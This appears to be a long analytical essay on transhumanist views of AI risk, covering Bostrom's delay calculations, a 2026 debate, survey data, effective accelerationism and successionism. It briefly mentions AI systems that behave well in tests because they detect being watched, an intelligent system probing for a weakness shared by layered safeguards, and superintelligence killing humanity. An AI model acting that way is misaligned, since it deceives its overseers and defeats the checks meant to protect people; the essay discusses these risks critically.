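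Wood argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Developers might misconfigure an AI, hackers might take it over, or several AIs might interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Because any one of these would be enough, he argued, their probabilities should be added, not multiplied. Addition is exact only if no two of them can happen together, but the error is usually small. For example, four independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 18.5%, compared with 20% by addition.

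Finally, Wood addressed More's complaint that precautionary regulation prevents learning by forbidding trial and error. He agreed that people should be free to make mistakes that cause local harm, since they can learn from them. But like Bostrom in 2002, he thought that mistakes which could bring global "ruin" call for a different approach.

More answered in the comments three days later. He denied wanting the benefits as fast as possible and pointed out that his essay listed measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. For example, he wanted existing liability law to apply to AI companies, whereas someone who only cared about speed would have asked for an exemption. He admitted being "uneasy" about multiplying probabilities and said he had ended up listing obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought this mostly suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he agreed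 that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

He conceded less on regulation. He argued that a central AI agency would almost always become the harmful kind of regulator, as he thought had happened with nuclear power in the United States, because officials follow their own incentives and industries capture the bodies that oversee them. This is a good reason to design regulation carefully or to doubt that it will work, but it does not answer Wood's point about ruin. Liability law does not answer it either, because it deters a company only if someone would survive to sue.

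### More's slower Singularity

More has since become less hopeful that progress will be fast. He published the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" that August. He expects existing businesses, regulations and habits to slow the effects of AI, so that progress comes as a surge rather than an explosion, much as he had argued in Hanson's symposium in 1998. A reader of the August essay pointed out that productivity in the United States grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% over the next 35 years. Someone, apparently More, agreed in a reply that recent decades gave little support to the idea of smooth exponential growth, though AI might change that.

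In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More also doubts whether today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. He thinks medical breakthroughs may come too late for his generation, so he recommends biostasis, his term for cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later.

These views weaken the case for hurrying. If change is gradual, people would have more time to correct mistakes, as More hopes, but many people now alive would die before AI could help them, whether or not anyone delays it. If biostasis works, those who choose it could wait through a long delay, but a catastrophe that killed everyone else would leave nobody to revive them.

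### What a year of waiting would cost

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives, and an unsafe one would kill all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths. Each percentage point the delay took off the risk of extinction would save 82 million lives on average, so it would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.76 percentage points.

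The answer changes with the assumptions:

| What a safe superintelligence would do | Whose lives count | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | People alive now | 0.76 percentage points |
| Prevent deaths from ageing only, about 100,000 a day | People alive now | 0.45 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | People alive now | 0.38 points |
| Postpone every death by ten years | People alive now | 0.15 points |
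| Prevent every death | People alive now, and 100 future people for each of them | 0.0075 points |

The fourth row counts years of life instead of lives. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left, a round figure from Bostrom, and would have 50 with the AI's help. In the last row, a delay still leads to 62 million deaths, but extinction means the loss of 101 times as many lives as before, so reducing the probability of extinction by about 1 in 13,000 is enough to justify the delay.

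These figures assume that little risk remains after the delay. If a lot remains, less is lost by waiting, because the people who die in the meantime might not have been saved anyway. Multiplying the first four figures by the chance that superintelligence is safe when it arrives accounts for this. With a 50% chance of disaster even after the delay, the first figure falls from 0.76 to 0.38 points.

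A year's delay is therefore easier to justify for someone who thinks the danger is greater. If the risk is 50%, the delay has to remove less than a fiftieth of it, but if the risk is 2%, it has to remove more than a third. At the present death rate, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7.6 percentage points, and a fifty-year delay by at least 38, probably more, because today's young people will grow old in that time.

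All this assumes that delay makes superintelligence safer, which More disputes. If a pause lets less careful developers catch up, or produces the sudden leap he fears, it could both raise the risk and lead to more deaths. The number of people who die of ageing determines how much safer a pause must make superintelligence to be justified, but people still have to judge how much safety researchers would achieve with the extra time.

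### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counted future people on a much larger scale than the table does, including all those who could live if humanity spread across the galaxies. He concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though any delay in developing the technology wastes an enormous number of potential lives. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of that future. One percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. Anyone who counts all those future lives equally should therefore accept even very long delays if they make survival more likely.

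Counting future people doesn't always favour delay, though. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi reject Bostrom's rule that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. They argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century, so the kind of civilisation that survives matters a great deal. By their reasoning, a pause that left AI in the hands of a dictator might be a mistake even if it reduced the chance of extinction.

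In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who declines to play is safe.

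In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance of immediate extinction, building superintelligence increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

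The 97% figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. Few people who want a pause want a permanent one. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A patient might accept an operation with a 97% death rate if there were no alternative, but would still wait a month if a better surgeon were coming.

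In Bostrom's later models of when to launch superintelligence, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people go on dying, so waiting is worthwhile as long as each further year removes enough risk to make up for the deaths. If the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch at once. If it starts higher, the best delay is typically a few years. Both very fast and very slow safety research favour launching early, because fast research soon removes most of the risk and slow research reduces it too little to justify waiting. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, it is best never to launch.

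These models probably overstate the harm of short delays. They give everyone the same chance of dying each year, about 1 in 40, to match the average of 40 remaining years of life. Only about 1 person in 130 actually dies each year, because so many people are young. The death rate among those now alive will rise as they age, but over the next year or two Bostrom's assumption makes waiting seem more than three times as deadly as it is.

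Other changes to the models make the best date earlier or later. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they put less value on the extra centuries. The same is true of people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best date is earlier. Someone old, ill or poor also has more reason to hurry than someone young and comfortable.

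Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the system to study, and to remain fairly fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for months or a few years at that stage. In some, it is also worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner.

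This plan depends on developers recognising when to stop and being willing to do so. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results. In his model, the tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model leaves out systems that behave well in tests because they detect that they are being watched, and competitors who don't pause.

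Bostrom reached different answers in 2003 and 2026 by counting different people, so his views changed less than Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) implied when it called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "a striking evolution in his thinking". In a note above the paper on a discussion forum, he said he had planned to analyse the effect on future generations too but set that aside to keep the paper from growing even longer. A reply below the paper, apparently his, said that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". It also acknowledged that people alive now care about their children's future, which favours waiting, and about their parents', which favours haste.

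*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that private and common interests differ. It found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom's figure for that higher risk is 97%. An elderly billionaire who cares only about living longer might have good reason to fund a project that would be a terrible gamble for everyone who comes after.

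### Solving ageing without superintelligence

The argument for hurrying also assumes that people need superintelligence to defeat ageing, and Bostrom recognises that his results would change if they didn't. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. This is because those 50 years would then carry less risk of death than ten years do now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he thinks it more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

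As part of his case for caution, Wood (2026) hypothesizes in *Removing the pressure to rush* that people tolerate more AI risk when they see no other hope of escaping old age. If so, real progress against ageing should make them more careful about AI. His only evidence is from conversations. He also has an interest in the matter as part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is seeking donations for experiments on mice.

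The foundation combines treatments that repair different kinds of damage in the body. It aims to at least double the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice, which normally have about a year left. Its first project, between 2023 and 2025, combined four treatments. Their benefits added up but did not double remaining lifespan. A second project will combine eight. Even if it succeeds completely, the treatments will still have to be made to work in people. In Wood's own hopeful scenario, affordable treatments take at least five years off people's biological age by 2035. That would not save most of the people whose deaths are cited as a reason for haste, but it would reduce the number who die during a delay, without risking extinction.

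### The debate of January 2026

Vita-More's Human+ AI Project organised an unmoderated online discussion between More, Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky on 9 January 2026. All four had been active on the Extropians' list in its early years. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, criticised public debate for having shrunk to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". Yudkowsky argued for prohibition, but none of the others argued for unquestioned acceleration.

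Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that More repeated that everyone is dying and that AGI could help. More also doubted that AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky answered a related point by saying that a machine with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", is as dangerous as a machine with one. This is a fair reply to the hope that complicated goals will be kinder than simple ones. More could still say that rival machines might restrain one another, though they might have no reason to protect people while doing so.

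More also said that large language models had done nothing truly novel and might not lead to superintelligence. That remark dated quickly, as the next month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that AI systems had solved proofs at the frontier of mathematics (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

Vita-More objected that Yudkowsky turned a possibility into a certainty. On her project's page she criticises his use of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that converts everything, including people, into paperclips, because she thinks it leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. Yudkowsky had already argued in his book that such feedback on a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one. In the discussion Vita-More favoured a relationship in which people also give some weight to what machines prefer, and preferred merging with AI to fearing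 it.

Sandberg took a position between them. He thought that nobody could prove a complicated AI perfectly safe, but that several imperfect safeguards together might be good enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a stack may have none that go all the way through. If each of five independent safeguards stops 90% of failures, only 1 in 100,000 gets past them all. But this calculation only holds if the safeguards fail for different reasons, and an intelligent system might look for a weakness they all share. Sandberg admitted that the layers would fail eventually. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, so his approach works best if people use the time it gives them to find something better.

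Yudkowsky wanted much more assurance than this before anyone built a superintelligence. He had some hope for making humans smarter first, since many people start out friendly and others can check whether they remain so. Until then he wanted the worldwide ban that he and Soares had proposed. When Vita-More asked about countries that broke it, he described an agreement by the United States and China to bomb the data centres of a country such as North Korea if it built AI anyway. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

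He also told the others that they disagreed about facts and predictions rather than values. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If superintelligence would still have a 99% chance of killing everyone after a year's delay, reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to justify that year, even counting only people now alive. Deaths from ageing matter much less to Yudkowsky's argument because he thinks a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly not save those people. Max More thinks it probably would, so he counts their deaths against a ban.

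But Yudkowsky's treaty would also have drawbacks. A war that killed 100 million people would kill about as many as die from all causes in 19 months. More feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and a count of deaths would leave out the resulting loss of freedom. Sandberg thought treaties could be surprisingly effective, but pointed out that AI is becoming more efficient and can run on less equipment, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which need huge enrichment plants. If a country could build superintelligence in secret, a treaty might do all this harm and still fail to prevent superintelligence.

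## How common is confidence about AI among transhumanists today?

No reliable figure exists for the share of transhumanists who are confident, dismissive or alarmed about AI, because there is no list of transhumanists from which a pollster could draw a random sample. The surveys that come closest date mostly from 2005 to 2013, and nearly all were about something else. Three of the four speakers in the January 2026 debate opposed a ban on superintelligence, but nobody knows whether transhumanists in general would divide the same way.

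### What the membership surveys asked

More than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 45% of them in the United States, answered its 2004 and 2005 surveys. One aim was to find ten statements people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists, according to Metanexus' *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*. In 2005, 94% of respondents thought that "being generally open and embracing of new technology" gives people a better chance of turning it to their advantage than trying to ban it. None of the ten statements mentions any danger from AI.

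The 94% doesn't measure confidence about superintelligence, because someone who is "generally open" to new technology can make an exception for one that might kill everybody. Yudkowsky does roughly that, since he wants to ban superintelligence but hopes to make people smarter. The Association had about 3,000 members in 2005, and most of them probably didn't answer. Without assumptions about the rest, the share of all members who were generally open could have been anywhere from about 34% to 98%.

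In the Association's third survey, released in January 2008, almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". The critic Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, took this to mean that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results. That depends on whether respondents understood "cataclysmic" to mean harmful. When the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) used almost the same statement in 2013, with the date changed to 2050, 52% of those who supported singularitarianism agreed, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Some of the 52% may have been alarmed, but many were probably looking forward to the upheaval they predicted.

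Only 46% of the 2008 respondents believed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society. Reynolds inferred that most foresaw conflict between the two, but some may have been unsure, and others may have expected everyone to become posthuman.

### Polls of readers and followers

IEET also ran quick polls on its website. In IEET's *Who, us worry?* (2009), readers were mostly optimistic that civilisation would survive the century, and every positive or neutral answer got more votes than any negative one. Another poll tested belief in bold predictions, such as that emerging technologies would end scarcity within fifty years. Many readers were apparently not convinced, according to IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, although the popular transhumanist blogs and mailing lists could give the impression that everybody was.

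The nearest thing to a measure of dismissiveness is a July 2010 poll in which IEET (2010) asked readers how worried they were that humans would become extinct in the next hundred years. A third dismissed the idea as rubbish, 21% were very worried, and 40% thought extinction might be improbable but couldn't be ruled out. The question covered every cause of extinction, so readers could have been thinking of nuclear war or an asteroid. IEET did not report how many people voted.

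A larger survey two years later may show less confidence than it appears to. Hank Pellissier, IEET's managing director, put 49 questions online for nine days in July 2012 with funding from Terasem, a transhumanist organisation, and 818 people answered. Pellissier (2012) reported in *Transhumanists* that 56.5% predicted "accelerating progress, then Singularity" for the next fifty to a hundred years, about a quarter predicted slow progress, and only 3.7%, or about thirty people, predicted extinction. But the Singularity answer didn't specify what would happen to people afterwards, so someone who expected a superintelligence to kill everyone in 2060 could have picked either that answer or extinction.

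Pellissier is unusually frank about how he found his respondents. One futurist told his 2,798 Facebook friends and 3,480 Twitter followers about the survey, and another told 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers. Amara Angelica, the editor of Kurzweil's news site, declined to post a link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methods. So the respondents were mostly people who already followed particular enthusiasts and chose to answer. Nine in ten were men, and more than half were under thirty.

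Recruiting more people through the same channels would not have fixed this. A percentage from a random sample of 818 people is probably within about 3.4 points of the truth. With volunteers, nobody can calculate the error, because it depends on how the people who didn't answer differ from those who did. A self-selected poll can show that an opinion exists and which opinions tend to go together among respondents, but not how common an opinion is in the movement or whether it has become more common since an earlier poll that reached different people. One reader of Pellissier's results nonetheless welcomed them as "a very powerful expert consensus" on what is morally right.

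More than 400 people answered IEET's 2013 survey, and 48% of them called themselves "technoprogressive", IEET's term for people who want democratic control over new technology. Such a group should be friendlier to regulation than the Extropians were. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reported that almost half of all respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, while a quarter supported only transhumanism. About a third of the transhumanists were therefore hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. In Hughes's experience, many transhumanists outside the survey also dismissed it as a religious belief in a "TechnoRapture". He cautioned that supporting singularitarianism did not mean expecting the Singularity to be good.

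Every group in that survey wanted IEET to give higher priority to reducing global catastrophic risks. This is the best evidence in these polls that transhumanists took such risks seriously, although the question again wasn't limited to AI. Hughes asked whether his readers were ready to support international police action against unsafe AI, and thought people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff.

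Drawing on his long acquaintance with the movement, Hughes (2012) wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that few Singularitarians were as anxious as de Garis about catastrophe, and few were as optimistic as Kurzweil about the average person's prospects. He thought most expected that they and other well-connected technologists would be among the lucky ones who merged with superintelligence. If he was right, many of them were confident about their own futures but much less so about everyone else's, a distinction that none of the polls could have measured.

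### LessWrong and the missing recent polls

LessWrong has surveyed its users in most years since 2009, and its results are far gloomier than those from surveys of transhumanists. In 2024, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that a catastrophe would wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and a quarter of respondents put the chance above 65%. In 2023, respondents were instead asked, in an older wording of the question, for the chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe. The median answer was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of catastrophe and roughly agrees with the 2024 result.

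These results cannot be used to estimate transhumanists' views. About half of the 2024 respondents considered themselves at least partly members of the AI alignment community, which exists because its members worry about AI. Only 5% had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, and 30% had decided against it. Participation has also fallen, from 3,083 people in 2016 to 279 in 2024. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls its demographic data "our best view into who's using the site", which is probably true, but the data cover only LessWrong users.

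There is no reliable poll of transhumanists or of the Singularity forums from 2023 to 2026. Wood collected many answers from futurists about how AI might develop into AGI, but Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* states under a separate heading that this was "*Not* an opinion poll". He wanted to improve the public discussion and contribute to a study by the Millennium Project, a network of futurists. All the usable figures for transhumanists therefore come from before ChatGPT, when superintelligence seemed remote to most people, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

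### What the forums allow

The rules of online forums are another kind of evidence, because they show which opinions people can express without being banned. The Reddit forum r/singularity has millions of subscribers and lets both optimists and pessimists post. The smaller r/accelerate began as a refuge for people who thought r/singularity and similar forums had filled up with opponents of AI. Its moderators ban users who argue for slowing or stopping progress towards AGI.

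Almost everyone on r/accelerate agrees that AI should advance quickly, but the forum is very weak evidence of how many people hold that view. Its existence suggests that its founders felt outnumbered, or at least harassed, in the largest community devoted to the Singularity. That larger community has grown so much since ChatGPT that many of its members have probably never heard of the Extropians. They often worry about jobs or about who will own the machines, so their pessimism may have nothing to do with extinction.

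Members of these forums also use "doomer" as an insult for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, and "decel", short for decelerationist, for someone who wants to slow it down. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observed that the online debate had begun to turn tribal, and gave "doomer" and, from the other side, "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and wants better safety tests can be called a doomer along with Yudkowsky, even though that person's views may be closer to More's. Where the label is common, people with moderate worries have a reason to keep quiet, so a forum's posts may make its members look more confident than they are.

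### Official statements and the pause letter

On 1 March 2005 the board of the World Transhumanist Association unanimously adopted a statement that supported developing more capable AI "for the benefit of humanity" and required "adequate safeguards" for any system powerful enough to be a potential risk. The board also said in the statement that sentient AIs would be entitled to moral consideration, and the religious magazine First Things reprinted that part in *Should machines one day be given the right to vote* (2005).

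This went further than the Transhumanist Declaration by naming AI. But the word "adequate" was vague enough that Goertzel and Yudkowsky could both have signed the statement, despite disagreeing about what would make an AGI safe.

The pause letter of March 2023 was a sharper test because signing it meant supporting a specific proposal. The best-known confident transhumanists declined to support it. Max More opposed it. Kurzweil said he did not sign because the criterion for which systems to pause, "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague to be practical, and because companies or countries that stopped might fall far behind those that didn't. He thought the signers' concerns could be addressed in a more tailored way, without holding up research in medicine, education and energy. Goertzel opposed a pause because he did not believe that large language models could become human-level general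 intelligences, so he saw no reason to stop work on them for fear of superintelligence.

These were personal statements and did not commit Humanity+ or the US Transhumanist Party, a small political party founded in 2014. There is no reliable figure for how many members of either organisation agreed. A list of transhumanists who did not sign the letter would be misleading, because it would include Yudkowsky, who did not sign because he thought its demands did not go far enough.

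Goertzel's Beneficial AGI conferences, in Panama City in 2024 and Istanbul in 2025, brought confident transhumanists together with people who study ethics and governance. The programme included safety, and a pause could be mentioned. But the conferences started from the premise that people should build AGI and make it beneficial. That premise is likely to attract people who accept it, and to make proposals about how to build AGI more welcome than proposals not to build it. There is no reliable count of how the audiences received either kind of proposal.

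### Effective accelerationism

In recent years, the most vocal confidence about AI has come from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism. A few pseudonymous writers started it on Twitter and Substack in 2022. The most prominent posted as "Beff Jezos", and in December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His company, Extropic, designs computer chips for AI.

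Verdon and his co-founders rested their case on thermodynamics. They borrowed from the physicist Jeremy England, who had studied how matter behaves when an outside source, such as the sun, keeps supplying it with energy. England's work starts from a known result about such systems. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards, and the ratio is exact:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

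Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore hard to undo. England suggested that, under some conditions, matter may tend towards arrangements that absorb and release energy well, and that this might help explain how life began.

The founders of e/acc extended this idea to history. They argued that life captures energy better than rock does, that intelligent life captures it better still, and that a market economy coordinates intelligent beings so that they capture even more. They concluded that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations that use ever more energy. They called this tendency the "will of the universe" and said people should go along with it. In their view, AI is the next stage, and trying to control it centrally would interfere with a process that adapts better than any planner could.

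The formula supports much less than this. It compares a process with its reversal and does not show that the process was likely to happen. Forest fires also give off a great deal of heat, so giving off heat does not set civilisations apart. Even if physics did make civilisations that use a lot of energy more likely, that would be no reason to promote them, just as the fact that everybody dies is no reason to oppose medicine. The argument also gives no reason to protect people. By its standard, a superintelligence that took the Earth apart to build solar collectors would be an improvement on humanity, because it would capture far more energy.

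In this respect, e/acc resembles Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. He left the question of what is good to the Powers, while Verdon and his allies left it to physics. Both arguments reach a conclusion about how fast to proceed without first showing that the result would be good for anyone now alive.

The Extropians borrowed from physics only as a metaphor, and hoped that particular people, including themselves, would live much longer and become much cleverer. The e/acc founders, by contrast, wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, and presented this as a difference from transhumanism. Other early e/acc writers insisted that they loved humans and counted human flourishing among their values. Many people who put "e/acc" after their names online probably meant only that they liked technology and disliked regulation, and it is impossible to tell from a profile label alone which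 version someone had in mind.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought some of these ideas to a larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Its list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism includes Beff Jezos and Kurzweil. He named "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies, and wrote that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had slowed it down were "a form of murder". This is the argument from delay, except that he did not weigh those deaths against the chance that AI kills people.

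He could leave that half out because he did not think such a danger existed. In an essay that June, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. He wrote that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. The basic argument for AI risk, however, only requires a machine to pursue a goal effectively, not to come to life. Andreessen's position is closer to the sceptics' than to Verdon's. He described markets and technology as a machine that works for people, whereas the e/acc founders were content for people to be one stage in something larger. He is also a major investor in AI companies. His manifesto is good evidence of what one influential man believed, but it doesn't show how many transhumanists agree with him.

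### Successionism

Successionists go further than the e/acc founders and accept that AI may replace humanity. Moravec was an early example. In his later book *Robot*, which Hughes quotes, he predicted that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and that this might routinely happen to humans who lingered on Earth.

The best-known recent defender is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. He gave a talk on "AI succession" in 2023 and set out his reasoning again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

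1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run.

2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.

3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.

4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He added that people can choose how to regard this, and might take pride in the machines as their offspring.

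Someone alarmed about AI could accept all four steps, which overlap heavily with the case for AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they accept the first step as a description of today's world and hope to change it. Sutton differs from them in his attitude to the outcome, which the four steps don't support. The comparison with parents' pride in their children doesn't support it either, since proud parents don't normally expect their children to kill them.

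The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so at a fairly small sacrifice to themselves. He suggested that artificial creatures designed to have excellent lives might use the planet's resources better than human descendants would. In that case, he concluded, humanity should arrange its own extinction, which could happen without violence if people stopped having children. His argument depends on the creatures being conscious, since unconscious machines would not have good lives, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. It also assumes that nothing is lost if better-off beings replace future people, which many philosophers reject.

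Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and events business, accepts the point about consciousness. He wants AGI to be a "worthy successor", with enough ability and moral value that people would gladly let it decide the future, and in June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco. He thinks most machines that companies might build in a race would be unworthy, so he favours international coordination to prevent such a race. A successionist can therefore be alarmed about how people are building AI now, and even want it slowed down.

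None of these three men speaks for the transhumanist movement, and no survey has measured how many transhumanists agree with them. The older polls offer only indirect evidence. In 2005, 81% of respondents to the World Transhumanist Association's poll said their ethics covered the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, a belief that successionists share. But 80% thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years, and 78% would consider having their minds uploaded if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person. People who give those answers want to be part of the future themselves, and would have little reason to welcome one that went well without them.

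## Is confidence about AI risk a reasoned view or a habit of the group?

Some of the sharpest criticism of confident transhumanists comes from inside the movement. David Wood hopes that people will defeat ageing and that advanced AI will help humanity flourish, but he thinks many who share these hopes discredit them. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, he gives that name to seven attitudes among Singularity enthusiasts that keep outsiders from taking the subject seriously.

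### The Singularity Shadow

Four of the attitudes have little to do with danger. One, "timescale determinism", is insisting that AGI will arrive by a particular date, such as 2045. Wood gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, but he compares confidence in a narrow range of dates to that of the Bible scholars who expected the rapture in 1843. Another, "hyping", is overselling a method, a company or a person, sometimes for money and sometimes out of a need for recognition. A third, "term overloading", is using the word "Singularity" for several ideas, such as exponential progress and conscious machines.

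"Singularity preoccupation" means treating everything else as trivial. In 2020 a newspaper cartoon showed waves labelled Covid-19, recession and climate change, each larger than the last. The blogger Alexander Kruel added two bigger ones behind them, for bioterrorism and AI. Wood found this version thought-provoking but warned against concluding that climate change can wait for a superintelligence to solve it. A disaster could damage the societies in which people will build AGI, making a flawed AGI more likely. It could also kill millions in the meantime, and he thought outsiders would be right to feel revulsion at enthusiasts who didn't seem to care.

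The other three attitudes bear directly on AI risk. "Outcome determinism" is certainty about how the Singularity will turn out. Wood traces the hopeful kind partly to a habit of noticing evidence of progress and discounting evidence of growing danger, and partly to the belief, which Yudkowsky held in 1996, that a supremely intelligent machine must be supremely ethical. Wood doubts that there is a single correct ethics for such a machine to find. He also worries about an "immature superintelligence", a system that is already very powerful but still has design flaws. Such a system could do irreversible harm even if it would eventually have become wise.

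Wood counts unwarranted pessimism as outcome determinism too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds like an example, though its prediction is conditional and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book to persuade people not to build superintelligence. Near-certainty is unwarranted only if the reasons for it are poor, so applying the label requires examining the arguments.

"Anti-regulation fundamentalism" is the belief that rules for AI are almost always counterproductive, so governments should not pass any that might slow it down. Wood replies by listing rules that worked, such as those that made cars safer, took lead out of petrol, protected the ozone layer and required dairies to pasteurise milk. He adds that nuclear power is hard to regulate, but nobody concludes that each operator should decide for itself which safety checks to skip. He also warns people who want AGI soon that politicians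 may try to close down the whole project if badly configured systems cause worse and worse accidents and there are no rules to deal with them.

These examples refute the claim that regulation never works. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because governments acted on leaded petrol and the ozone layer after scientists had found the damage. Few prominent transhumanists now hold the fundamentalist view in its pure form. The young Yudkowsky came close when he told his followers to prepare to evade any regulation of AI. But in 2000 Kurzweil wanted regulators to play a part, and More accepts that liability law should apply to AI companies.

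### Hoping not to die

Wood's account of "risk complacency" is the part of the Shadow where he tries hardest to explain confidence rather than describe it. Some enthusiasts expect a superintelligence to cure the diseases of old age, and fear that particular people, perhaps including themselves, will die if it comes too late. They also fear that public discussion of danger will lead politicians to interfere with AI research and slow it down. So they avoid the subject or offer glib reassurances. If they can't silence talk of "doomsday scenarios", they try to make it look ridiculous.

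On this account, these people "know well that there are risks", and their problem is not a mistaken forecast. Someone could privately put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, consider that risk worth taking for a chance of not dying, and laugh at the danger in public. Such a person would be dismissive without being confident, but people who heard only the laughter couldn't tell.

Kurzweil is an obvious test case because his hope of defeating death is so personal. His father died of a heart attack at 57. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that, by his own account, this loss first led him to explore what future technology might make possible, and that he has become certain his father will be back soon. He told *Rolling Stone* that a person is "a mind file" without a backup. But he doesn't behave as Wood's account predicts. He defended Bill Joy against people who thought dangerous technologies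 impossible, and he has written at length about how AI could go wrong. His hopes may have made him too easily satisfied with his own answers, especially the merger, but those answers have the same weaknesses whatever his motives.

The behaviour Wood describes is easier to find on r/accelerate and in the use of "doomer" as an insult, but the motive there is uncertain. Some members may want to live forever, while others may want cheap goods or just be tired of arguing.

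Someone who will soon die without a new treatment can reasonably accept a larger risk than someone who won't, as Bostrom's calculations show, so a wish to live longer isn't automatically a bias either. It becomes a bias when it lowers a person's estimate of the risk, and a problem for everyone else when it leads that person to hide the risk from others who would also bear it.

### Critics who reject the whole subject

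Wood also blames the Shadow for a mistake that critics make. When "over-enthusiasts" make claims that are too optimistic, too precise or too vague, "over-critics" conclude that the entire field has the same flaws. He thinks this helps explain why some AI professors and heads of AI at large companies make error-filled statements about AGI. In his view, the case for taking the Singularity seriously is sound regardless of the bad claims people make in support of it.

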